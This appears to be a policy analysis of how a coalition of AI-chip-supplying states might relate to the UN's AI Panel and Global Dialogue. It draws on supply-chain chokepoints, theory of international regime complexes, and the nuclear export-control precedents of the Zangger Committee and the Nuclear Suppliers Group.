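# How a Club of Chip-Supplying States Could Relate to the UN's AI Bodies

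## The UN's two AI bodies and the states that supply AI chips

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised computer chips. Firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan dominate their production, and each of these places performs at least one step that few others can. Each government can use export licences to deny foreign buyers the chips or the means of making them. A chokepoint is a step that so few firms or states perform that they can deny it to others.

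The UN General Assembly, a universal body (one open to every state), has created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess existing research and make no binding rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, open to all UN members.

Governments that decide who may buy AI chips currently have no duty to consult the UN's Panel, and the UN's Dialogue has no authority over export licences. If these governments coordinate their decisions, their group could carry out what the UN bodies agree, compete with them, or do a different job alongside them. Which of these is possible depends first on what the UN bodies are authorised to do and who controls each part of the chip supply chain.

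### What resolution 79/325 provides

The two bodies go back to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 together with its Pact for the Future. In the Compact, member states promised a panel and a dialogue but left the details open. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out those details. Member states adopted this twelve-paragraph resolution, A/RES/79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

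One of its most important limits is in the preamble, which confines both bodies to "the non-military domain". This matters for chips because a processor that trains a chatbot can also train a targeting system, and governments that restrict chip exports usually give military reasons. The UN bodies can discuss what such chips do for hospitals or labour markets, but not the military concerns. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) followed this limit in its first report, leaving out military AI, autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technology so far as this concerns the military domain.

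The General Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members for three years, from a list that the Secretary-General recommends after an open call. They serve in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. The members synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but they cannot inspect data centres or demand documents from chip makers. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, and they may add thematic briefs on narrower subjects. The Panel can therefore report that a few countries hold most of the world's computing power, but it cannot tell the Netherlands whom to supply.

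Governments have no formal say over the text of these reports. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the AI Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers, and each cycle takes six to seven years. The AI Panel has to report every year, and its designers wanted it free of government influence. Developing countries had argued for a limited channel through which governments could give it administrative guidance, but richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. Oweke is less sure that the AI Panel is independent of industry, since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

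Because of this independence, no government in a group of chip suppliers can strike out a sentence it dislikes about the concentration of chip production. But governments have not endorsed the findings either, so a group that acted on them could not claim that the world's states had approved them.

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its purpose is discussion, under seven headings that include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights and open-source software. None of the headings mentions chips. The closest is the one on capacity gaps, which includes helping developing countries build capacity in high-performance computing, a concern for buyers of chips rather than suppliers. The General Assembly gave the Dialogue no instructions on export controls or on what a supplier may ask of a buyer.

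Two Co-Chairs run each Dialogue, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write their own summary, which commits no state. For the second Dialogue, the Co-Chairs must also, at the Assembly's request, hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The common understandings would fall far short of a treaty, but they would be the first text from this process that governments themselves had negotiated. Anyone who wants chip suppliers to carry out UN norms needs such a text, because scientific findings and Co-Chairs' summaries are not norms.

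The UN's two AI bodies have very little money behind them. The Secretary-General has to provide secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", and states, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Assembly only encourages other UN agencies to take the two bodies' work into consideration. If a group of suppliers wanted inspectors or a chip registry, it would have to pay for them itself.

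The future of the two bodies is also uncertain, because under the resolution's last paragraph the General Assembly may decide whether to continue them at the Compact review, in the session that opens in September 2027. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that experts at a July 2026 meeting saw an imbalance between the Panel, which has a three-year remit, and the Dialogue, which has a mandate for only one more meeting. The resolution is less restrictive than that, since the Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue annually and simply fixed the occasions for 2026 and 2027. Even so, suppliers that tied their export rules to the Dialogue before the review would be relying on a meeting that the Assembly could drop.

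### The first cycle: July to September 2026

The United Nations (2026) released the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with a first comprehensive report to follow in 2027. According to the Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. These figures exclude clusters that their owners keep secret. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. China's share of the models, about a third, is roughly double its share of the computing power. Hardware is therefore an imperfect guide to what a country can build, and denying countries chips may not determine who builds AI.

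The Panel came closest to discussing supplier power in a passage on dependency. It expected national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. It said that better global access to computing, regional development and wider language coverage would make lagging countries less dependent, which would reduce the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and open new markets for suppliers. Here the Panel treats withholding computing power as a danger to those who lack it. Suppliers who wanted to withhold chips for safety reasons could find better support elsewhere in the report, where the Panel warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking.

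The report makes no recommendation on any of this. Tanner and colleagues write that the Panel's Co-Chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made none because they thought policy advice would politicise the evidence. The Panel named the global AI supply chain, from raw materials to discarded hardware, as an area where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, and it offered to take on new tasks from member states. A request for a study of civilian chip supply would fit that offer.

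Five days after the release, the Dialogue met for the first time, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The United States took part only at working level. Six months of consultations had brought in over 1,500 written submissions, in which, Tanner and colleagues note, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is awkward for any plan to attach safety terms to chips, because most governments come to the Dialogue hoping for more computing power, and such a plan would offer it only on conditions.

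The Dialogue could not have imposed or forbidden such terms in any case. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticizes the UN for lacking the institutional or legal authority to turn talk into action, although it can bring people together and lend weight to their concerns.

Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two Co-Chairs, said some months before the meeting that it should connect existing initiatives instead of duplicating them. This idea bears directly on small groups of states. The closing plenary was titled "Dialogue of Dialogues", but the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes only ninety minutes of moderated exchange on the meeting's key messages.

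Chatham House, a think tank in London, gives the phrase "Dialogue of Dialogues" a much fuller meaning. Its *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a lasting approach in which smaller coalitions move ahead on shared priorities and the UN links them. The links would be technical: shared terminology, comparable classes of risk, and incident reports that one country's regulator can read alongside another's. Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that a minimum version could be ready by 2027.

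Chatham House describes two kinds of coalition. In a regulatory coalition, governments, researchers and laboratories develop common standards on a problem such as watermarks for AI-generated content. In a compute coalition, countries pool computing resources to depend less on the AI superpowers, and the examples given are plans by the European Union, Brazil and African states. These are all efforts to gain computing power, and none is a group that controls the supply of chips, so the proposal as it stands was not designed for suppliers. Chatham House acknowledges that its approach cannot bind the United States or China, and that it cannot compete with Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on chips and AI supply chains, or with China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The approach would give a group of chip suppliers somewhere to report but would not require them to do so.

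Tammsaar and the other Co-Chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, published their summary on 8 September 2026. It runs to 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the Co-Chairs saw views converging:

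- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

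The second area includes a call for access to "relevant technologies and resources". A chip buyer could cite this against export controls, but the wording is too general to win the argument. The Co-Chairs reported no convergence on the matter most important to a group of suppliers. They wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) identifies these differences as the problem for the next round.

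### The calendar for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Cha Ji-hoon, the ambassador of South Korea, as the new Co-Chairs (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The review of the Global Digital Compact follows in September 2027. Governments therefore have about five months before the New York meeting to work on the common understandings, and about four months after it to decide whether the whole process should continue.

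Cha's appointment puts South Korea in an unusual position for a chip-supplying state, because its government will know early and first-hand what other UN members can accept. According to the Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026), South Korea is expected to play a coordinating role in the preparations. Its government also wants to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. A Co-Chair is supposed to serve all members, and nothing suggests that Cha will use the post to promote Korean chip policy.

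### How an AI chip comes about, and who holds each step

An AI chip goes through a chain of specialised work in which each step depends on the one before.

**Design.** Engineers use special software to lay out the chip's billions of tiny switches, called transistors. The leading design firm, NVIDIA, and the main makers of the software are American.

**Lithography machines.** A chip factory uses light to print a chip's design onto discs of silicon (wafers). The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that use it. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to the research site MacroPolo.

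**Fabrication.** A factory prints and etches the wafer layer by layer until it holds finished processors. The industry names each generation of the process after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer and denser chip. TSMC of Taiwan leads, with Samsung of South Korea some way behind.

**High-bandwidth memory.** A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so memory makers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor. The dominant makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

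Packaging, the last step, joins the processor and its memory stacks on a common base so that they work as one unit. The most important method for AI chips is TSMC's CoWoS process.

The table's 80% and 60% figures come from the Panel, which gives them as minimums. The other two come from Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis, and give only a rough idea.

| Step | Leading firms | Where they are | Share of the world market |
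|---|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | NVIDIA | United States | 80% or more |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 80% or more |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 80% or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Over 60% for the top three; about 88% for the two Korean firms |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan | About 75% |

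Japan's strength is in materials. Closelooknet puts its share of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires, at over 90%.

Of these chokepoints, memory and packaging were the ones that held back the output of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging capacity that year, measured by value. They used only about 12% of the advanced processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon that come out of fabrication. The memory shortage is so severe that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

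The difference matters for export policy. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are used almost exclusively for AI, so restricting them would affect little else. Because the most advanced wafers also go into phones and personal computers, a government would have to distinguish AI chips from phone chips before restricting wafers.

The suppliers also depend on one another. Garg (2026) reports in *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* that SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of ASML's EUV equipment by the end of 2027, so the Netherlands has leverage over South Korea's chokepoint as well as Taiwan's. In memory, neither South Korea nor the United States can shut out a buyer alone, because the other country's firms could step in once they had capacity to spare. Suppliers therefore have a practical reason to coordinate, since a refusal by one works best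 when the others do not undercut it.

Taiwan complicates any link to the UN. It holds two of the five steps but is not a UN member and has no seat at the Dialogue. The Panel gives TSMC's location only as "in East Asia". A chip arrangement run through the UN would leave out the government with the largest part in production. If an arrangement gave Taiwan full membership, China would very probably oppose it at the UN.

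China is also the country most likely to build a second supply chain. An undated MacroPolo profile puts SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 7 nanometres, behind TSMC and Samsung, which could then make 5-nanometre chips in volume. China was much stronger in packaging and testing, with a quarter of the world market and one of the three dominant firms, JCET. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory in the profile were foreign. Because the profile is undated, it may understate what China can do now. The Panel's figure of 15% of computing power does not show how much China can make itself, because it counts clusters by location, regardless of who made their chips. How long the chokepoints last, and with them any bargaining power the suppliers have, will depend on how quickly Chinese firms close the remaining gaps.

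### A supplier club and its three possible relations to the UN

A supplier club is a limited group of states that produce a critical good and coordinate the terms on which others may obtain it. Its main tool is the condition of supply, which a buyer must meet before a supplier state permits an export. For AI chips, the condition might be a promise not to resell them or a safety test for the models the buyer trains on them.

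Such a club could relate to the Panel and the Dialogue in three ways:

- As an implementing arm, it would apply norms or findings that the UN bodies had set, for instance by writing the common understandings of 2027 into export licences, and would report back to them.
- As a rival, it would claim the same task as the UN bodies and follow different rules.
- As a separate layer, it would do a different task, such as deciding who gets chips while the UN bodies assess evidence and host discussion, with no hierarchy and no direct conflict between them.

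## Nested, overlapping and parallel institutions

A small group of states may belong to a wider body but not obey it. The two may also do different jobs without the group being subordinate to the wider body. Political scientists have been developing terms for these differences since the 1980s, mostly from cases in trade, security and the environment.

### Textile quotas inside the world trade regime

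The standard example of a nested institution is the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, which governments negotiated in the 1970s. Under it, rich countries set quotas on imports of textiles and clothing from developing countries. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), then the main agreement on world trade, generally discouraged quotas. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, in *Nested Institutions*, summarise how the political scientist Vinod Aggarwal explained the outcome in work published between 1983 and 1998. The negotiators had to fit the special rules for textiles into GATT's existing norms. Western governments also wanted the allegiance of developing countries in the Cold War, so they were more accommodating on textiles than they would otherwise have been.

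Nesting can also help an institution survive a crisis. During the currency crisis of 1992 and 1993, France and Germany had alternatives to saving the European Monetary System, and some might have been better for each country in the short run. They saved it because its collapse would have endangered the Maastricht Treaty and the wider European project.

Parallel institutions handle related but separate activities. The World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor, deals with trade and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) deals with monetary matters, and neither works inside the other.

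Aggarwal also argued that governments will place an issue inside a wider institution if it is fairly unimportant to them, but if it is very important, they will prefer a parallel institution that they can insulate from the rest. Chips are clearly very important to governments, which restrict them mainly on military grounds. By this argument, chip-supplying states would rather work separately from the UN than under it.

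A theory by Johnson and Urpelainen, which Henning and Pratt (2021) summarise in *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes*, suggests the opposite. It holds that governments integrate two sets of rules when cooperation under one undercuts the other. Chip restrictions can undercut the UN's aim of spreading computing power. But the theory assumes that governments seek the best joint result, whereas chip suppliers and buyers want different things, and the suppliers can refuse to integrate anything. Aggarwal's prediction therefore seems safer here.

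### Two meanings of "nested"

A club can be nested in a wider body by membership, if all its members also belong to that body, or by authority, if it accepts that body's rules as superior. Scholars often compare nested institutions to Russian dolls, each inside a larger one, but this comparison obscures the difference between the two kinds of nesting.

Suppose a wide body U has members A, B, C, D and E, and a club K has members A, B and C, so K is a subset of U. U adopts a rule that sellers must treat all buyers alike, while K's members agree to sell only to buyers who accept inspections. If D refuses an inspection, U's rule entitles it to the goods but K's rule bars the sale. Membership alone does not determine which rule takes priority. If K's charter gives priority to U's rules, K is nested in U by both membership and rules. If K's members recognise no such priority, K and U are overlapping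 institutions, even though all of K's members belong to U.

A, B and T can also form a club and agree to follow U's rules, even though T is not a member of U.

| Club's members | Does the club accept U's rules as superior? | Nested by membership | Nested by authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, C | No | Yes | No |
| A, B, T | Yes | No | Yes |
| A, B, T | No | No | No |

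Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific economies, is a real example close to the third row. Henning and Pratt cite Aggarwal's finding that APEC's founders designed it to be nested within GATT. Yet APEC admitted both China and Taiwan in 1991, about a decade before either joined the WTO. Taiwan's absence from the UN would therefore prevent a chip club from being nested in the UN by membership, but would not in itself prevent the club from accepting UN norms.

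For most other clubs, nesting by membership in the UN is almost automatic, since nearly every state belongs, and it is a very weak guide to how the club will behave. Researchers who measure these relations distinguish the two senses of nesting. The statistical models in Pratt (2018), *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, control separately for shared membership and nesting.

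Alter and Meunier (2009), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, doubt that the distinction between nested and overlapping institutions has much effect on politics. By default, international law does not rank one treaty above another, so an institution inside a larger one may be as free to act independently as any other. This is a strong objection to nesting by membership, but it is weaker where governments have written a ranking into their treaties. The UN Charter forbids regional organisations to use force without the Security Council's authorisation, and the African Union's protocol on peace and security recognises that the UN has primary responsibility for peacekeeping.

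Even then, the order may cover only some questions. When the European Union unified its rules on banana imports, it had to satisfy the rules of its single market, its promises to former colonies and its duties under GATT. The new rules took four years to write and still broke WTO law.

### Hierarchy and the division of tasks

The term "regime complex" comes from Kal Raustiala and David Victor's 2004 study of who governs plant genetic resources, such as crop genes. They found that agreements on biodiversity, intellectual property and agriculture all had rules for the same material, and none ranked above the others. Orsini (2023), in *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance*, quotes their definition: "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

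Scholars still disagree about whether a regime complex must be nonhierarchical. Alter and Raustiala (2018) treat the lack of an agreed hierarchy as its key feature. Henning and Pratt leave this out of their definition because some groups of institutions do develop a hierarchy, and researchers who exclude those groups from the start cannot explain why some develop one and others don't. The two views are compatible in practice, since a field may have no overall hierarchy while two of its institutions have a clear order between them.

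Henning and Pratt measure regime complexes on two dimensions. Hierarchy is the extent to which institutions recognise the right of others to make definitive rules. Differentiation is the extent to which they perform different tasks. Either can be high while the other is low, as these cases show:

| | Similar tasks | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear hierarchy** | Peacekeeping | Financial regulation |
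| **No hierarchy** | Biodiversity | Climate change |

In financial regulation, separate bodies write standards for banks, securities and accounting, and the Financial Stability Board mediates where their areas overlap. Governments rarely play one body off against another. In peacekeeping, the UN and regional organisations send similar missions, but the regional organisations usually want the UN's authorisation and money, which limits disputes between them.

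Climate institutions specialise in different tasks, which prevents many conflicts, but none has the authority to settle those that arise. The UN's climate convention could become the umbrella for the rest, but the main emitting countries have not wanted to give it that role. In biodiversity, where institutions do similar tasks and none has priority, the rules are poorly coordinated and have done little to slow the loss of species.

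A chip club could be an implementing arm of the UN bodies, a separate layer, or a rival. Only the implementing arm would need a hierarchy between the club and the UN bodies. A separate layer would resemble the climate institutions, so some friction with the UN would be normal. A rival would fall into the same category as the biodiversity institutions, where Henning and Pratt expect the most conflict between rules and the least change in what governments do.

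They treat one institution as subordinate to another only if the other has a recognised right to direct it. Sharing information, linking work procedures or sitting on each other's boards is not enough. By this test, a chip club that sent the Dialogue an annual report, or gave a UN official an observer's seat, would still not be subordinate to the UN.

Hierarchies form most easily around an institution that was first in its field, as the World Bank was in development finance. The UN's two AI bodies lack this advantage. The General Assembly set their terms in 2025, six years after the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued its AI principles and two years after the G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers.

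### How to measure deference

An institution can accept another's authority without any charter requiring it. Pratt calls this deference and searched for it in more than 2,000 policy documents from international organisations working on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. Pratt scored each reference by one organisation to another from one to five: one for a passing mention on an unrelated subject, two for a mention of the other's rules in the same field, three for an attempt to coordinate, four for joint work or an endorsement of the other's rules, and five only for explicit acceptance of the other's authority. APEC scored five in 2002, when it announced that its members were carrying out the Security Council's resolutions on terrorism.

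Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to concentrate their rule-making on separate parts of the field. Organisations with weaker member states tended to defer to those with stronger members. Organisations also deferred for efficiency, to pool different resources.

The link with specialisation is a correlation, so specialised organisations may defer more easily because they have less to lose. But the finding on power is a reason not to assume that a small club will defer to the UN just because the UN is larger. The UN can also defer to a much smaller body, as the Security Council did when it accepted rules on counterterrorism from the Financial Action Task Force. Expertise may explain that case better than power, since the Security Council has powerful members of its own.

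### Forum shopping, regime shifting and strategic inconsistency

Where several institutions deal with one issue, a government that dislikes the rules of one can turn to another. Alter and Meunier describe three ways of doing this.

In forum shopping, a government picks the institution most likely to decide in its favour on a particular problem. Some governments have invited election monitors they expected to be friendly, then used disagreement between monitors' reports to defend suspect elections.

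Regime shifting has the larger aim of changing the rules themselves. In the 1990s, developed countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from the UN's specialised agency to the trade regime, where they obtained the TRIPS agreement. Developing countries, outmanoeuvred there, turned to other institutions. They encouraged the World Health Organization to speak on the balance between patents and public health, then cited its statements in the WTO to negotiate exceptions.

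Strategic inconsistency means creating a rule in one institution to contradict a rule in another. Developing countries did this when they promoted interpretations of intellectual property that conflicted with TRIPS. Each government could then choose which version to follow.

Chip-supplying states could move safety rules from the UN, where buyers hold a majority, to a club that has no buyers as members. Buyer states could write a right of access to computing power into the UN's 2027 common understandings, then cite it to challenge the club's conditions of supply.

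However, forum shopping does not always weaken rules. In *Race to the Bottom?*, Pratt (2018) models it as a trade-off between the burden and the benefit of complying with an institution's standard. Each state has a preferred level of policy *p* between 0 (lax) and 1 (strict), and an institution offers a benefit *b* to any state that meets its standard *s*. For a state below the standard, the burden of complying is *s* − *p*, so it complies only if *s* − *p* is no larger than *b*.

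If an institution offers a benefit of 0.3 to states that meet a standard of 0.8, a state at 0.6 would lose 0.2 by tightening its policy and gain 0.3, so it tightens. If a second institution offers the same benefit for a standard of 0.6, the state already qualifies there and leaves its policy unchanged. The second institution may also attract a state at 0.4, which would have lost more than it gained by meeting the first standard, but Pratt concludes that total policy change across all states falls or at best stays the same.

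The result can change if the stricter institution offers a larger benefit. If its benefit is 0.5 and the laxer one's is 0.2, the state at 0.6 now nets 0.3 from the strict institution and 0.2 from the lax one, so it chooses the strict one. Pratt found this pattern in election monitoring, where approval from a demanding monitor is worth more, and where additional monitoring organisations were associated with larger policy changes. Among development banks, whose loans are close substitutes, additional institutions had no discernible effect, so there was no evidence that competition either lowered standards or raised them.

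The model applies directly to chips. A supplier club can attach safety conditions to its exports as long as its chips are sufficiently better than those buyers can get from other sources, such as China.

### Who gains from complexity

In 2009 Daniel Drezner argued that having many institutions governing the same issue may benefit powerful states more than others, partly because following many sets of rules takes lawyers and experts, whom rich governments can most easily afford. Robert Keohane and David Victor took a more favourable view in their 2011 study of climate change, arguing that a loose set of climate institutions is more flexible and adaptable than a single comprehensive one.

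Both claims can be true, since Drezner asked who benefits, while Keohane and Victor asked how well the system adapts. The evidence on each is mixed.

Orsini collects several findings that count against Drezner. Hollway and Koskinen analysed the network of fisheries agreements and found the European Union and Russia at the centre of the bilateral agreements, but small states, especially those whose own fish stocks were under threat, at the centre of the multilateral ones. In forest policy, non-governmental organisations moved between institutions more skilfully than business groups, but they first needed enough money to attend the meetings, which supports part of Drezner's argument. In the fight over medicines, weaker states secured some flexibility, but the basic requirements of TRIPS stayed in place.

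The climate institutions are adaptable, but Henning and Pratt judge their record on emissions to be patchy and short of what is needed to limit warming to 2°C.

Drezner's argument is the stronger of the two for chips. The small states in these examples gained influence over agreements they could help write, but a chip supplier controls a physical good and can refuse to export it without winning an argument in any forum. A second supplier would help a buyer much more than additional institutions to complain to.

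### What researchers have measured for AI

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) observed that political scientists had paid more attention to uses of AI than to the emerging architecture of global regulation. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg produced the first systematic map of that architecture in 2025, covering more than a hundred institutions. They found that these institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and are only weakly differentiated by function, according to the summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). That places AI near biodiversity in Henning and Pratt's scheme, in the part where forum shopping is easiest.

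The map may not represent chip governance well. An earlier version of the project, presented by Geith as *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, covered institutions only from 2015 to 2024, and Guey and colleagues note that the 2025 map also stops before the newest bodies appeared. An average across a hundred institutions can also hide large differences between particular pairs. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposed institutions by task into seven models, including scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and the enforcement of restrictions. The UN Panel fits the first, the Dialogue fits the second, and a supplier club that set conditions on exports would fit the third. The tasks of a chip club and the UN bodies would therefore differ more than those of AI institutions usually do.

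Guey and colleagues used public documents to code fifteen AI instruments and institutions by how each admits members and what it emphasises. They summarised emphasis by adding the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting those for rights and safety. The UN's two bodies, coded together, scored zero on this measure, with universal membership and the highest possible score for attention to development. Other readers might score the documents differently, and the team did not test for this. More important for chips, none of the fifteen controls the supply of anything. Most of the narrower bodies admit members by region or shared values, whereas a supplier club would admit states according to what they produce.

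*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes a more basic objection to using this theory for chips. It accepts that "regime complex" describes the governance of commercial AI well, with its mix of standards bodies, ethics boards and regulations. But it treats American chip controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency as opposed security systems with incompatible goals, rather than as institutions governing a shared problem. That is a fair description of relations between the United States and China, but it fits less well for the many countries that buy chips, attend the Dialogue and belong to neither camp, because export conditions and UN norms both bear on the same purchase.

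The lack of a central institution has led to a debate about whether AI needs one. Guey and colleagues summarise Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) as concluding that fragmentation has real costs but also real benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt. Later proposals have mostly accepted fragmentation. Klein and Patrick, in a Carnegie Endowment study (2024), expect several institutions with different memberships, and would more often extend existing ones than build new ones. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that only a distributed network can keep up with the pace of AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some researchers favour strengthening the present mix because they think new treaties or institutions are infeasible in the near future.

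A central institution for chips would need authority over export licences, which the UN bodies lack and only the supplier states could grant. Fragmentation is therefore the realistic starting point, but it has a drawback, mainly for buyers. Alter and Meunier point out that overlapping institutions make it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. If a country is refused chips, the club could tell it that the UN handles access, and the UN could tell it that exports are a national matter. Fragmentation also spreads risk, since a chip club could keep working if the General Assembly ended the Dialogue in 2027.

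The present arrangement may not last. Elsig, Kim and colleagues argue that regime complexes become more hierarchical as their institutions become more closely linked. A club that began separately from the UN bodies could later become their implementing arm, or the UN bodies could come to rely on the club.

### Four questions for every case

The theory yields four questions that can be put to any supplier club and the universal body beside it.

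1. **Where does the club's authority come from?** It may come from a mandate that the universal body gave, or from the members' own laws and their control of the good. A club of the second kind can carry on if the universal body objects.
2. **Whose rule prevails in a conflict?** A charter may answer this, but a real dispute is better evidence. If the two have never clashed, the reason may be that their tasks differ.
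3. **Who reports to whom?** A report shows hierarchy only if the body that receives it has a recognised right to direct the one that sent it.
4. **Who belongs to both?** Shared members can carry norms from one institution to the other, or move an issue to whichever suits them. States that belong only to the universal body have to live with conditions they had no part in writing, and a supplier outside the universal body, as Taiwan is outside the UN, has no vote on the norms that a club might agree to apply.

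## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group beside the weapons treaties

For decades, governments that supply nuclear and chemical goods have coordinated their export rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) operates alongside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which nearly every state has joined. The Australia Group operates alongside the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, which ban those weapons. No treaty created either club, but the NSG has much closer links to the NPT than the Australia Group has to the two conventions.

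### A treaty clause that needed a list

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and, according to the United Nations (2026), now has 191 parties. Under the treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and they must pursue disarmament. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

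Article III.2 of the treaty bars parties from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material involved is under safeguards. This condition mattered most for buyers outside the treaty, which might have accepted no other limits.

The treaty did not define "especially designed or prepared". If each exporter had decided for itself which pumps or valves counted, the least strict could have won the orders. Fifteen supplier states, some of which had not yet joined the treaty, therefore met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 under Claude Zangger of Switzerland. According to the group's own history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), they sought a common definition and common export procedures "on a basis of fair commercial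 competition".

The Zangger Committee, as the group became known, drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. A buyer outside the NPT must meet three conditions:

- It must not use the material for nuclear explosives.
- It must accept IAEA safeguards under an agreement with the agency.
- It may re-export the goods to another state outside the treaty only if that state accepts safeguards too.

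These rules have no status in international law. Each member told the others that it would apply the rules through its own export laws. Most members then sent identical letters to the head of the IAEA, who circulated them to all the agency's member states in September 1974. The IAEA published the rules but did not vote on them.

The committee now has 39 members, all NPT parties that can supply goods on the list. It describes itself as a technical body for interpreting Article III.2 and keeps political dialogue out of its meetings with other countries. It functions almost as an implementing arm of the treaty, because it turns one sentence of the text into a list that customs officers can use.

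However, the treaty's members never appointed the Zangger Committee. They hold review conferences about every five years, and the 1975 conference noted the suppliers' requirements without naming the committee. In 1990 one of the conference's own committees named the Zangger Committee and urged all states to adopt its requirements, but the full conference adopted no final document. Half a century after the first list, the Zangger Committee (2025) was still asking NPT parties to invite all states to adopt its rules as minimum standards.

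### A second club, outside the treaty

India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, the test broke promises to Canada and the United States that India would use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began to meet in London. More governments joined over the next three years, and the group became the NSG.

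A new group could include suppliers that were outside the NPT and regulate more than Article III.2 covers. Francisco Tropepi, an Argentine ambassador, explained the second point to the 2026 NPT conference on behalf of the NSG's chair (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). The article leaves out technology, such as the design of a reactor, and dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The NSG's guidelines cover both.

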